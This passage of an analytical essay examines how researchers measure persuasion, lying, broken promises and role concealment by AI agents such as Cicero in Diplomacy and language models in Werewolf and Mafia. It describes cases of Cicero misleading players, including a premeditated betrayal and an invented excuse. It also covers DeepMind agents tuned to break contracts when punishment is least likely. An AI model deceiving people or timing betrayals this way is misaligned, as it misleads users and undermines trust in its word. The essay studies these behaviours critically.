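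DecisionQE puts persuasion and compliance at opposite ends of one scale, so a respondent who scores as less persuasive automatically scores as more compliant. In the Diplomacy games, Cicero was both less persuasive than people and harder to persuade. No questionnaire with a single scale like this could reproduce that pattern, so influence and resistance need separate measurements, as in the table of four success rates. The low human scores on DecisionQE do not conflict with people's higher success rate in Diplomacy, because the two studies measured different things.

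### What the Werewolf games add

The Werewolf games had eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a witch. The seer could check one player's identity each night, and the witch had one antidote and one dose of poison. In games played only by models, with roles assigned at random, the models with lower questionnaire scores won 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 40% to 51% for the moderately persuasive group.

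Each model's win rate comes from 72 games, so the margin of error is about 11 or 12 percentage points. The best of the more persuasive models won 37 games, and the worst of the more compliant ones won 39. The label "compliant" is relative, since even the lowest-scoring model averaged 86 out of 100. The models also differed in general ability, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.5, and the comparison does not separate the effect of ability from that of style.

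He and colleagues then fixed the roles in six line-ups and ran 20 games with each. The werewolves won nine games in each of two line-ups where more compliant models played them, but only two games in each of two line-ups where more persuasive models did. The researchers conclude that a compliant style helps a werewolf stay hidden.

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. The published rates at which each model guessed other players' roles imply that the same two OpenAI models were the werewolves in both line-ups with two wins. They also imply that models from Zhipu and ByteDance, the makers of the two lowest-scoring models, were the werewolves in one of the line-ups with nine wins and in another with only four. The contrast may therefore reflect weaknesses of two particular models, the choice of opponents or luck.

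Another 20 games each had one person and seven models. The villagers' side won seven of the ten games in which the person was on that side, and the werewolves won eight of the ten in which the person was a werewolf. The werewolf result doesn't establish that people are good at misleading models, because with only ten games the true win rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The werewolves also win as a team of two, so the person may not have persuaded anybody.

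In one of the published games, the human player, a werewolf, falsely claimed to be the seer, vouched for Gemini's player and called for a vote against DeepSeek's player. Gemini's player said it would side with the human and urged everybody to vote the same way, but then voted against somebody else. Only three of the eight players voted against DeepSeek's player: the human, the other werewolf and a player whom DeepSeek's player had just criticised.

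The next day, the person accused the real seer, played by GPT-3.5. Claude said it leaned towards following the accusation but voted against the person instead. Nobody else backed the accusation, and the group voted the person out. The other werewolf, GPT-4.1, survived and won the game for their team two days later. Both of the person's proposals had failed, and two models had voiced support without acting on it.

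In another published game, all seven models began their first speech with one of two stock sentences. Four said they would look at speeches and votes before judging, and the other three said they would not reveal their roles for now. When speeches are this formulaic, differences in the models' persuasiveness can have little effect on the result.

Researchers could apply the Diplomacy measure to Werewolf by asking each player, before the discussion, whom they intended to vote for. If a speaker then accused a different player and the listener switched their vote to that player, the attempt to persuade would count as a success. The models in these games already keep a numerical estimate of every other player's trustworthiness, so only the people would need to enter something new. With more than one person in each game, this would give success rates for all four combinations of speaker and listener,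 where each is either a person or a model.

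## Broken promises, lies and suspected lies

The persuasion formula scores an honest offer and a false one alike, so honesty needs measures of its own.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a player accepting an offer in bad faith. Germany and Austria had been good allies for most of the game. Germany suggested that Austria send its armies east with German support and take on Turkey and Italy, while Germany dealt with England and France. Austria called this a perfect plan, said it was happy to follow through and thanked Germany. Immediately afterwards, Austria betrayed Germany, which had not expected it.

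Austria made a promise it did not intend to keep, broke it, and left Germany with a false belief. A player can do any one of these without the other two, so counting one does not reliably show how often the others happen.

### Deception, lies and broken commitments

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in another player, but researchers disagree about whether it requires intent. Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception when a player changes plans without saying so, even if the player did not mean to mislead, because the listener may act on the old promise. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero by what it leads others to accept, regardless of what its designers intended. By contrast, Peskov and colleagues told the players in their 2020 games that a lie is a statement the speaker knows is false and makes in order to deceive.

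Wongkamjan and colleagues counted moves that players promised but did not make, messages that senders marked as lies, and messages that recipients marked as lies. These can be observed, whereas measuring deception directly would require knowing what the listener believed before and after each message. The table gives an invented example of each one occurring without the other two.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
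|---|---|---|
| Deception | Causing or sustaining a false belief | Russia asks Germany how it gets on with England. Germany replies, truthfully, that they fought all last year, but leaves out that they have just made peace. Russia wrongly concludes that they are still enemies. |
| Declared lie | A message that its own sender marked as untruthful when sending it | Germany promises England to move to Sweden, plans to attack Norway instead, and marks the message as a lie. It then thinks better of the attack and moves to Sweden after all. |
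| Suspected lie | A message that its recipient marked as untruthful | Germany promises to move to Sweden, means it and does it, but England marks the message as a lie. |
| Broken commitment | A move that a player said they would make and did not make, whatever the reason | Germany promises to move to Sweden, hears of a French attack, tells England that the fleet must go to Denmark instead, and sends it there. |

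In practice, these categories are less distinct. Players in the 24 games could mark anything they felt was deceptive as a lie, including hedging about an alliance. Germany might therefore have marked its reply to Russia, even though every word was true. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive on purpose without saying anything untrue.

Some of the real cases resemble the last row, except that nobody warned the other player. In one game, England told Germany that it was holding London and marked the message as truthful, but then moved its army from London to Edinburgh. In another, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked its answer as truthful and then moved in. The records cannot show whether these players meant what they wrote and changed their minds within the ten minutes, or mislabelled a lie.

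### Counting broken commitments

Call *m* a move that player *i* has told player *j* they will make, and *F*ᵢ player *i*'s final orders. Each commitment then receives the score

BC(*m*, *F*ᵢ) = 1 if *m* ∉ *F*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

If Germany tells England that its fleet will go to Sweden, and the final orders send the fleet anywhere else, the score is 1. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment. The formula uses only the message and the final orders, not the initial orders or later messages, so Germany's warning about Denmark does not affect the score.

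Wongkamjan and colleagues applied this formula to the moves that their parser extracted from the messages and found 228 broken commitments.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

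Across both kinds of recipient, the detector found a broken commitment in 1.3% of people's messages and 0.64% of Cicero's. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, even after a moderate correction for clustering within games. The rates differed less by recipient. Chance could easily explain the difference between people's two rates, 1.5% and 1.2%, and the difference between Cicero's two rates.

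As with persuasion, the comparison depends on whether the count is per message or per game. Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it wrote about twice as many messages per game, so its total per game was almost as high. The detector found 1.4 broken commitments per game for each human player and 1.3 for each copy of Cicero. A person at the table would therefore have received about as many broken promises from a copy of Cicero as from another person, roughly 0.20 per game from each copy and 0.25 from each person.

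Neither count is adjusted for how many promises each side made. A message such as "good luck this year" contains no commitment to break. If people put specific moves into a larger share of their messages than Cicero did, they had more opportunities to break their word, and their rate per promise might be no higher. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report the number of commitments. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which compares four newer language models playing against other models, calculates its rate per promise, which is the better way to measure reliability. It also found that some models changed their behaviour sharply against stronger opponents, so Cicero's rate might also have been different against people who could beat it.

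### Whether the ranking survives the detector's errors

For broken commitments, the detector had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. Both figures come from a sample of 4,792 messages that experts also judged:

| | Detector reported a broken commitment | Detector reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts saw no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

The detector's precision is 20 out of 39 and its recall is 20 out of 28. With so few cases, the true precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 66%, and the true recall from about 53% to 85%. The detector was meant to find broken commitments, but the experts judged whether a message was a lie, so some of the 19 apparent false alarms may be commitments that players made sincerely and later broke.

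The detector was much more precise for persuasion, at 0.81, than for broken promises, although the persuasion formula is more complicated. This is probably because the two formulas treat misread messages differently. If the parser extracts a move that nobody had in mind, the persuasion formula usually records a failed attempt at persuasion, whereas the commitment formula nearly always records a false case of a broken promise.

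A detector that is wrong half the time can still rank two groups correctly if it is equally prone to error with both. In the sample, it raised a false alarm on 19 of the 4,764 messages in which the experts saw no lie, or 0.4%. Call this rate *f*, the recall *r*, and the true share of broken commitments *t*. The share of messages that the detector reports is then

reported share = *r* · *t* + *f* · (1 − *t*)

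which gives

*t* = (reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If *f* and *r* were the same for people and Cicero, the true rate would be about 1.3% for people and 0.34% for Cicero. The gap would grow from a factor of two to nearly four, because false alarms would make up a larger share of Cicero's small total. Equal errors would therefore make the difference look smaller than it is.

The main threat to the ranking is that the parser may have misread some senders' messages more often than others'. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not break its errors down by sender. People's messages were less explicit, so the parser may have misread them more often, but the researchers trained it on messages between people, which may have made it better at reading them.

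For errors of this kind to explain the whole gap, false alarms would have to be about four times as common in people's messages as in Cicero's. About 67 of the 98 cases attributed to people would then be false, compared with 44 of Cicero's 130. People would account for about 60% of all false alarms, although they wrote only 27% of the messages. That is a large imbalance, but nothing published rules it out. Sorting the 19 false alarms by sender would largely settle the question.

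In a small check that did not involve the parser, experts read messages from four of the games and judged which were lies. They found 16 lies among 1,611 messages that people had sent (1.0%) and 12 among 1,868 that people had received (0.6%). Across all the games, three quarters of the messages people received came from Cicero. The detector found a difference in the same direction, but with so few lies, the difference in this check could easily be due to chance.

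People probably broke their word more often per message than Cicero. Little evidence supports a finer ranking of the four rates, and "twice as often" could be much too high or much too low.

### Lies that involve no move

The detector checks only moves that a player promised, so it misses most of what players lie about. For example, when Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance, the person playing Italy answered "Of course!" and offered to work together against Austria if Turkey did not build too many fleets. Wongkamjan and colleagues classify this answer as deceptive, but it contains no specific move to compare with Italy's orders.

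The detector can also miss promises about moves. In another game, Germany and France exchanged several messages about demilitarising their border and cooperating against England. Their agreement covered the Ruhr, but Germany moved in that same turn. The detector could not reconstruct the agreement because it looked back only as far as the previous message.

Peskov and colleagues' games, in which only people played, give an idea of how much such a detector leaves out. The senders marked 842 of their 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted these lies by keyword:

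| Subject of the lie | Number |
|---|---|
| Moves | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | 28 |
| False excuses | 27 |
| Withheld information | 24 |
| Other | 459 |

Only about a third of the lies concerned moves. The sorting is crude, since any message containing a word such as "support", "attack" or "hold" counts as being about moves. "I'm going to Burgundy" would be classed as "Other", while "hold on a minute" would count as a move. (The categories also add up to 824 rather than 842.) But a second result supports the finding that most lies weren't about moves. In a test sample with 80 lies, the researchers' parser found no proposed moves in at least 41 of them.

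Lies about moves made up 1.7% of the messages in those games, close to the 1.5% rate of broken commitments between people in the games with Cicero. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the first figure comes from senders' labels and keywords and the second from comparing messages with orders.

Lies about moves may be a minority of lies, but they can be harmful. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues describe a position in which Italy told France that its army in Tyrolia would move to Munich. France believed this and lost Burgundy to Germany, and then Marseilles. Had France seen through the lie, it could have defended Burgundy and kept an army that it had to disband. A false promise of lasting friendship may do just as much harm over several turns, but comparing it with a single set of orders will not reveal the lie.

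The conclusion that people are more deceptive than Cicero is limited because it depends on broken commitments. Declared lies can't be compared, since people labelled their own messages but Cicero did not. Broken commitments leave out false claims about alliances, third parties and the past, whichever side makes them.

### Declared lies

People marked 318 of their own messages in the 24 games as lies, of which 273 went to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide the 273 and the 45 by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. By that calculation, people lied to Cicero six times as often as to each other.

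These percentages are correct as shares of everything people wrote. But they do not show how likely a message to Cicero, or to a person, was to be a lie, because people wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero. For that, each number of lies has to be divided by the messages that went to the same kind of recipient:

| Recipient | Declared lies | Messages to that recipient | Share of all human messages | Share of messages to that recipient |
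|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 273 | 5,151 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| A person | 45 | 2,276 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often per message as they lied to each other. The rest of the sixfold difference arises because there were more copies of Cicero to write to. (The two message counts add up to 7,427, or 32 more than the published total, which is too few to affect the result.)

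Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, lying to Cicero carried little risk, while a person who caught a lie might retaliate for the rest of the game. Lee writes that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as a program, which fits this explanation. The published totals cannot confirm Lee's claim because they are divided by who received the lies, not by whether the player had identified the program yet.

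The human-only games suggest a different reading. In those games, people marked 4.9% of their messages to one another as lies, close to the 5.3% for messages to Cicero. In games with Cicero, the rate between people was only 2.0%. People may have lied to Cicero no more than they would have lied to a human rival, and been more honest than usual with the few other humans, whom they had reason to see as allies against several copies of a strong program.

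The two sets of games differ too much to decide between these readings. In Peskov and colleagues' games, each player sent about 206 messages, nearly twice as many as each human player sent in the games with Cicero, and the players were different people. The players in the Cicero games could also label their own messages "neutral", so they may have marked some half-truths as neutral instead of as lies. But they used a slightly broader idea of deception, which should have raised their rate rather than lowered it.

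People told Cicero far more declared lies per message than they told each other, but they broke slightly fewer detected commitments to it. So either many of the lies to Cicero were about something other than the moves the detector could check, or the detector missed them.

In the four games, senders marked 75 of the 1,611 messages as lies, and the experts agreed about only three of them. The experts also counted 13 messages as lies that the senders had not marked. An expert can compare a promise with the orders that followed, but only the sender knows whether an offer of friendship was sincere. Wongkamjan and colleagues also point out that some senders were honest when they wrote and broke their word later.

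For the same reason, the detector's recall of 0.71 means that it finds about 71% of the lies that experts recognise, not 71% of all lies. Its recall would probably be much lower if measured against the senders' own labels.

### Suspected lies

People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1% of those from other people (162 of 2,276). They suspected Cicero twice as often, although the detector found half as many broken commitments per message in Cicero's messages to them as in other people's.

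Broken promises can explain only a small part of this suspicion. The detector found 53 broken commitments in Cicero's messages to people. Even if all 53 were real and the recipients had marked every one, about 950 of the 1,005 suspected lies would remain unexplained. Some of those messages may have been false in other ways. For example, Cicero might misstate its relations with a third player without promising any move.

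Jonathan May, one of the researchers, offered another explanation when he told Lee that Cicero's talk over a game is "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This can be true even though Cicero rarely broke commitments, because a message that is vague, contradicts an earlier one or repeats a stock phrase may promise nothing specific for the formula to count. A reader who has to label such a message "truth" or "lie" may well choose "lie". If this happened often, part of the 14.4% reflects Cicero's incoherence rather than apparent dishonesty.

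Players also knew that a program was at the table, and many could tell which powers it controlled. In a post-game survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had. Neither the survey nor the lie labels can show how much players were reacting to what Cicero wrote and how much to what they expected of a program. Testing this would require some players to receive the same messages without knowing that a program might have written them.

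Suspicion was a poor guide to lying in any case. For messages between people, both the sender's and the recipient's labels exist:

| | Recipient suspected a lie | Recipient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender declared a lie | 5 | 40 |
| Sender did not | 157 | 2,074 |

Recipients caught five of the 45 declared lies, or 11%. Only 3% of the messages they suspected were declared lies. If they had picked 162 messages at random, the expected number of correct guesses would be

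45 × 162 / 2,276 ≈ 3.2

Picking at random would produce five or more correct guesses about 20% of the time, so these labels are not good evidence that people could detect one another's lies at all. But 45 lies are too few to rule out a slight ability.

Players look slightly better at spotting lies when judged by the experts' hand labels. People received 1,868 messages in the four games and suspected 289 of being lies, including five of the 12 that the experts considered lies. Chance alone would catch about two of the 12, and five or more only about 3% of the time. People may therefore have had some sense of when a promise was about to be broken, which is the kind of lie that experts can recognise from the orders. Even so, 284 of the 289 suspicions were wrong by the experts' judgement.

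Lies are hard to detect partly because they are rare. When only one message in 50 is a lie, even a reader who catches half of all lies and wrongly suspects just 5% of honest messages will be wrong in five accusations out of six. The players did much worse, catching about a tenth of one another's lies and suspecting 7% of the honest messages.

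## Whether an agent built to be honest can deceive

Cicero's low rate of broken commitments fits Meta's description of it as "largely honest", but *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls it "an expert liar". The survey, published in *Patterns* in 2024, draws on the game logs that Meta released with its own paper. Peter Park told Courthouse News that he had doubted Meta's description from the start. Well-timed betrayal is an advantage in Diplomacy, so he found it suspicious that such a successful player would be honest.

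### What Cicero's makers claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that controlling Cicero's messages through its planning system had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further on Twitter, writing that they had designed Cicero never to backstab intentionally and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". In their main text, Park and colleagues leave out this explanation about messages and take Lewis to mean that Cicero would not attack its allies. Under Lewis's narrower claim, Cicero may attack an ally but should not promise peace while planning the attack.

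"Largely honest" describes how often Cicero misled people, so a few lies would not contradict it, but even one deliberate lie would contradict Lewis's claim.

The training method gives his claim some support. Cicero's language model learned from human messages that contained many lies. Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each message with the orders it implied, not the orders its sender went on to give. If Germany wrote that it was moving to Sweden and then attacked Norway, the label was meant to be Sweden. The model could therefore learn from a lie which words go with which moves. During a game, the planning system gives the language model the moves that Cicero plans to make.

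To make the labels more reliable, the researchers trained the labelling model without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on this "truthful" subset, but only the labelling model was restricted to it. The model that writes Cicero's messages learned from both honest and dishonest turns.

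Cicero's messages are linked to its plans only for the current turn. For later turns, another model predicts what a person in Cicero's position would intend, so a promise of support next year does not describe anything Cicero has planned. Hostile plans also caused difficulties because people who are about to attack rarely say so, which left few honest examples to learn from. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's messages occasionally contradicted its plans.

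### The cases in the game logs

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, off England's east coast. It then promised England that it would help defend it if anybody moved into the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise.

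The order of the messages rules out that Cicero made an honest promise and only later planned to attack. But the plan may have changed twice. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message, so it could have dropped the attack while talking to England, promised protection in line with the new plan, and then gone back to the old one. Or the language model may have written a message that contradicted the plan, and the filter may have missed it. To decide between these explanations, one would need the orders Cicero had planned when it wrote to England, but Park and colleagues infer the plan from the messages.

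In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to set up a demilitarised zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say its repeated deception helped it win, but we can't tell from a single game how Cicero would have done if it had kept its word.

In another case, Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, then broke it by attacking. Russia asked why, and added that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero replied that, to be honest, it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. This is weaker evidence of deception than the North Sea case, because nothing in the exchange shows that Cicero was planning to attack when it made the agreement.

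In the last case, which was unrelated to moves, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have made the player trust Cicero more by making it seem like a person with a private life.

Meta did not contest the deceptions. According to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*, it told Agence France-Presse that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* calls it short-sighted to regard game-playing agents as harmless, because abilities developed for games can contribute to deceptive products elsewhere. Both points could be right, but they concern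 the danger such agents pose, not whether Cicero deceived anyone.

### Does deception need an intention?

Somebody who accepts the facts in these cases can still deny that Cicero deceived anyone:

1. To deceive people is to try to make them believe something false.
2. Cicero's planning system looks for moves that bring a good result, and no part of it aims at a false belief.
3. Cicero can therefore break its word or make mistakes, but it cannot deceive.

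The first premise is close to the traditional definition of lying, which is to say something you believe to be false so that the listener will believe it. Park and colleagues reject this premise for AI systems, because nobody has settled whether such systems have beliefs or intentions at all. Their own definition requires no intention, and it is the first premise of their case against Cicero:

1. An agent deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth.
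2. Cicero's messages gave players false beliefs about what it would do.
3. These false beliefs were not a coincidence, because they served the goal of winning, for which Meta had built Cicero.
4. Cicero therefore deceived people, whether or not it had intentions.

Park and colleagues defend their definition of deception on practical grounds. A person who acts on a false promise is harmed in the same way whatever went on inside the system, so they ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. They also think that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals. According to functionalism, a leading theory in the philosophy of mind, a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in producing behaviour, and circuits could play that role as well as neurons can. Other theories require particular kinds of mental representations, which AI systems may lack. Some researchers hold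 that language models only play roles, or only predict the next word. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still play a deceptive role, and that we can observe whether its words lead people to true or false beliefs.

The survey's definition of deception is very broad, however. It includes language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because they learned to imitate human text rather than to tell the truth. By that definition, calling Cicero deceptive is a much milder charge than calling it an "expert liar".

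The third premise also needs more evidence than a few examples. If false messages are no coincidence, they should be more common when they benefit Cicero. Researchers could test this by estimating how much Cicero stood to gain by breaking each of its promises. The premise would be well supported if Cicero mainly broke the promises it stood to gain from breaking. If the potential gain made no difference to how often it broke them, error would be the better explanation.

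The case for Cicero's innocence is weakest at its second premise, because the planning system does take account of what other players have been led to expect. When Cicero coordinates an attack with one player, it predicts the victim's moves assuming the victim does not know about the plan. The filter that drops damaging draft messages also works by estimating how each draft would change the recipient's moves.

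These parts could together produce a betrayal that Cicero had not planned. Suppose Cicero, playing France, honestly promises to protect England in the North Sea. If England accepts, Cicero predicts that England will leave the sea lightly defended, which makes an attack there look more profitable than before. Cicero gives only a small weight to keeping its orders consistent with its conversations, so its next calculation may favour attacking. The promise would then have created the opening for the attack, even though every message matched Cicero's plan at the time and Cicero never calculated how to create a false belief. Nobody has shown that this happened in the North Sea case.

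Other researchers have proposed categories between honest error and deliberate deceit. *The evolution of deception* (2021) distinguishes agents that have learned a deceptive policy and apply it mindlessly from agents that deliberate and intend to deceive. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) similarly distinguishes learning by trial and error that a trick works from working out what another player will infer. It mentions Cicero as an agent that hides information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description fits poorly, since Cicero predicts every opponent's moves and, when it filters messages, predicts them again for each draft. But Cicero predicts what players will do rather than what they believe, and it does not consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so it could not have planned to win a player's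 trust one year and exploit it three years later.

How to correct the behaviour depends on why the agent breaks its promises. If it does so only because it recalculates its plans, its makers could give more weight to earlier promises or have it announce when its plans change. An agent that was trying to give people false beliefs would probably find another way to mislead them if its makers blocked one.

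### When the plan changes and the listener is not told

Much of the dispute is about promises that were true when Cicero made them. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception, but Lewis's claim covers only what Cicero planned when it wrote the message. The argument for calling the silence deceptive is that a promise leads the listener to expect a move. If the speaker then chooses a different move and has time to say so but doesn't, the speaker knowingly leaves the listener with a false belief.

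Promises in Diplomacy are not binding, and every player knows it, so the rules don't require players to tell each other when their plans change. But players may still believe a promise, and England may leave a province undefended because it believed one. A player who changes an order in the last few seconds of a negotiation cannot warn anyone, which is a better objection to expecting a warning than the rules are.

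Cicero often had time to issue a correction, but its design did little to prompt one. A separate model decided when to write and to whom, based on the conversation and the board but not on Cicero's current plan. Bakhtin and colleagues added a rule that made Cicero contact a player when its first plan of the turn involved helping that player or attacking a common enemy with them. They describe no such rule for withdrawing a promise. If Cicero had drafted a warning that it was now going to attack, the filter against revealing harmful information might well have removed it. Bakhtin and colleagues did much more to make Cicero's promises match its plans than to keep the listener informed when those plans changed.

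### Text with no plan behind it

The message about the girlfriend was false when Cicero sent it, but it is not clear what Cicero would have had to know for it to be a lie. The plan that guides its messages contains only orders for units, not where Cicero has been or whether its servers have failed. Bakhtin and colleagues had noticed that the language model invented remarks about personal life, other games and problems with the website, because people often discuss these things while they play. They treated this as a fault and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but the filter did not catch the message about the girlfriend.

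Under the traditional definition, lying means asserting something one believes is false. Cicero had no record of the truth to compare its statements with. Park and colleagues use a looser definition from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, under which lying means asserting something one does not believe. Cicero might meet that definition, but a parrot would too if its words count as assertions.

Indifference to truth, which some researchers call "bullshit", is probably a better description. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite Oliver Deck's 2023 argument that the ability to bullshit explains part of AI's success at persuasion. In an appendix, Park and colleagues attribute the girlfriend message to a goal of winning by gaining trust. Imitation explains it with fewer assumptions, since people who disappear from an online game for ten minutes do say such things.

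The player was still misled, and the researchers bear some of the responsibility because they had not told players in the league about Cicero. The experiment depended on players believing that Cicero was human, and its mention of an invented girlfriend supported that false belief.

Cicero's explanation for attacking Russia may be another case of text that was not based on a plan. Fear of a Russian betrayal could have been the real reason, because the planning system does predict whether a neighbour will attack. But that system passes only moves to the language model, not the reasons for them, so even a correct explanation would have been a plausible guess. Bakhtin and colleagues say they could not control how Cicero explained its actions, and that the language model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind complicated moves.

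### Examples and rates

Jonathan May told Lee that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous", but Park told Courthouse News that it had become "a master of deception". May had measured how often Cicero broke commitments and persuaded people, while Park and his colleagues had searched the logs for cases of deception.

Even a fairly honest agent will produce striking cases if it writes enough messages. In the 24 games with people, the detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to human players. At that rate, the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in Meta's league would contain about 40, or one per game. If the detector was equally accurate for messages from Cicero and from people, correcting for its errors lowers the estimate to fewer than 30. The league games had shorter turns and players who did not expect to face a program, so the true number may have been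 quite different. But a reader of the logs could expect to find several broken promises even if Cicero kept its word far more often than not.

The rates do not clear Cicero of deception either, because the detector checks only specific moves and would probably have missed most of Park and colleagues' cases. Promises to help against an invader or not to attack do not specify a move, and Cicero's claim to be on the phone with a girlfriend was not about orders.

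The logs therefore show that Cicero misled people, and the rates suggest that it broke specific promises about moves less often per message than people did. Neither shows whether it planned to mislead anyone. To find out, researchers would have to compare each message with Cicero's plan at the time and check whether the plan changed before the turn ended.

### Whether breaking agreements pays

Park originally suspected that a strong Diplomacy player could hardly be honest. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested how much agents gain by breaking agreements. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, took agents that had learned to play without talking and let them make formal contracts about the next turn. Because the agents didn't use ordinary language, it was always clear what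 they had agreed and whether they had kept to it.

The agents were tested with two forms of contract. In a peace contract, both players agree not to enter each other's supply centres, attack each other's units, or help anyone else do either. In the more detailed form, the players agree on every move that both will make. The agents simulated what might happen under different contracts and looked for ones that benefited both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that didn't negotiate, and those that negotiated peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

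Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" made agreements and chose its moves as if it had made none. A "Conditional Deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the move that would benefit it most, even if the contract forbade it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each mix of agents, so chance cannot explain the gap.

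These agents also show why the argument about intention is hard to settle from behaviour. Both could break the same promise to an honest partner, but the Simple Deviator ignores its contracts without considering what its partner expects, whereas the Conditional Deviator exploits its partner's reliance on the contract.

The other agents could defend themselves. Some refused to make further contracts with an agent that had broken one. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, actively worked against it for the rest of the game. Such an agent *i* chose moves that maximised

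*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the chance of the agent that broke the contract, and α sets how much importance it gives to punishment. The researchers used α = 1, so reducing the offender's chance by one point was worth as much as raising its own by one point. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

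Kramár and colleagues next looked for the best way to cheat players that punish broken contracts. Their "Learned Deviator" kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rose above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. From then on, it behaved like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried different thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the thresholds that worked best.

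| | Peace contracts | Detailed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent, all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 1.7% advantage in the last row is tiny. If every game has one winner, it means winning about 14.5% of games rather than 14.3%. The researchers ran a little over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. If the figure comes from those games alone, its margin of error is nearly 3% either way, so there may have been no advantage. The agent waited until its opponents were weak before cheating, so its high share of wins after a breach doesn't show that cheating caused them.

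An agent can therefore play well and be almost entirely honest when other players punish broken agreements. People also hold grudges, which weakens Park's inference that Cicero was dishonest because it succeeded. But an agent that rarely breaks promises may still be acting in bad faith. The Learned Deviator kept nearly all its contracts because the researchers had tuned it to wait for the most profitable moment to break one, as some people do in Diplomacy.

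A Sanctioning Agent reduces its own chances of doing well when it punishes another player. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of such agents was only nearly stable. If the agents went on learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate, and that agents could keep records of how others behaved in earlier games.

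## Hiding a role in Mafia and Werewolf

Concealment means keeping the other players from suspecting one's role while they look for it. A mafia player may persuade others, for instance by steering a vote towards a bystander, but doesn't have to change anybody's plans. Saying little and agreeing with the majority may be enough if the group has no reason to accuse them. Such a player would get no credit under the persuasion formula from the Diplomacy games, although they did what the role requires.

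Few accusations alone do not show that a mafia player hid well, because most bystanders attract few accusations too. The difference between the two is more informative:

suspicion gap = P(others suspect a player | mafia) − P(others suspect a player | bystander)

If the gap is zero, the group does no better than guessing. If it is large, the mafia are giving themselves away.

Studies of hidden-role games mostly report crude results, such as who survived or won. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Survival* that these results can mislead. A player can make poor decisions and still win because of strong teammates, and a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while doing little to help the werewolf team.

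### GPT-4o and people before the same judge

Kao and colleagues come closest to measuring concealment in the same way for models and people. They used 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o and 28 between people. As a judge, they had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read the daytime transcripts, without being told the roles, and name two players as mafia. They interpreted lower accuracy as better concealment by the mafia.

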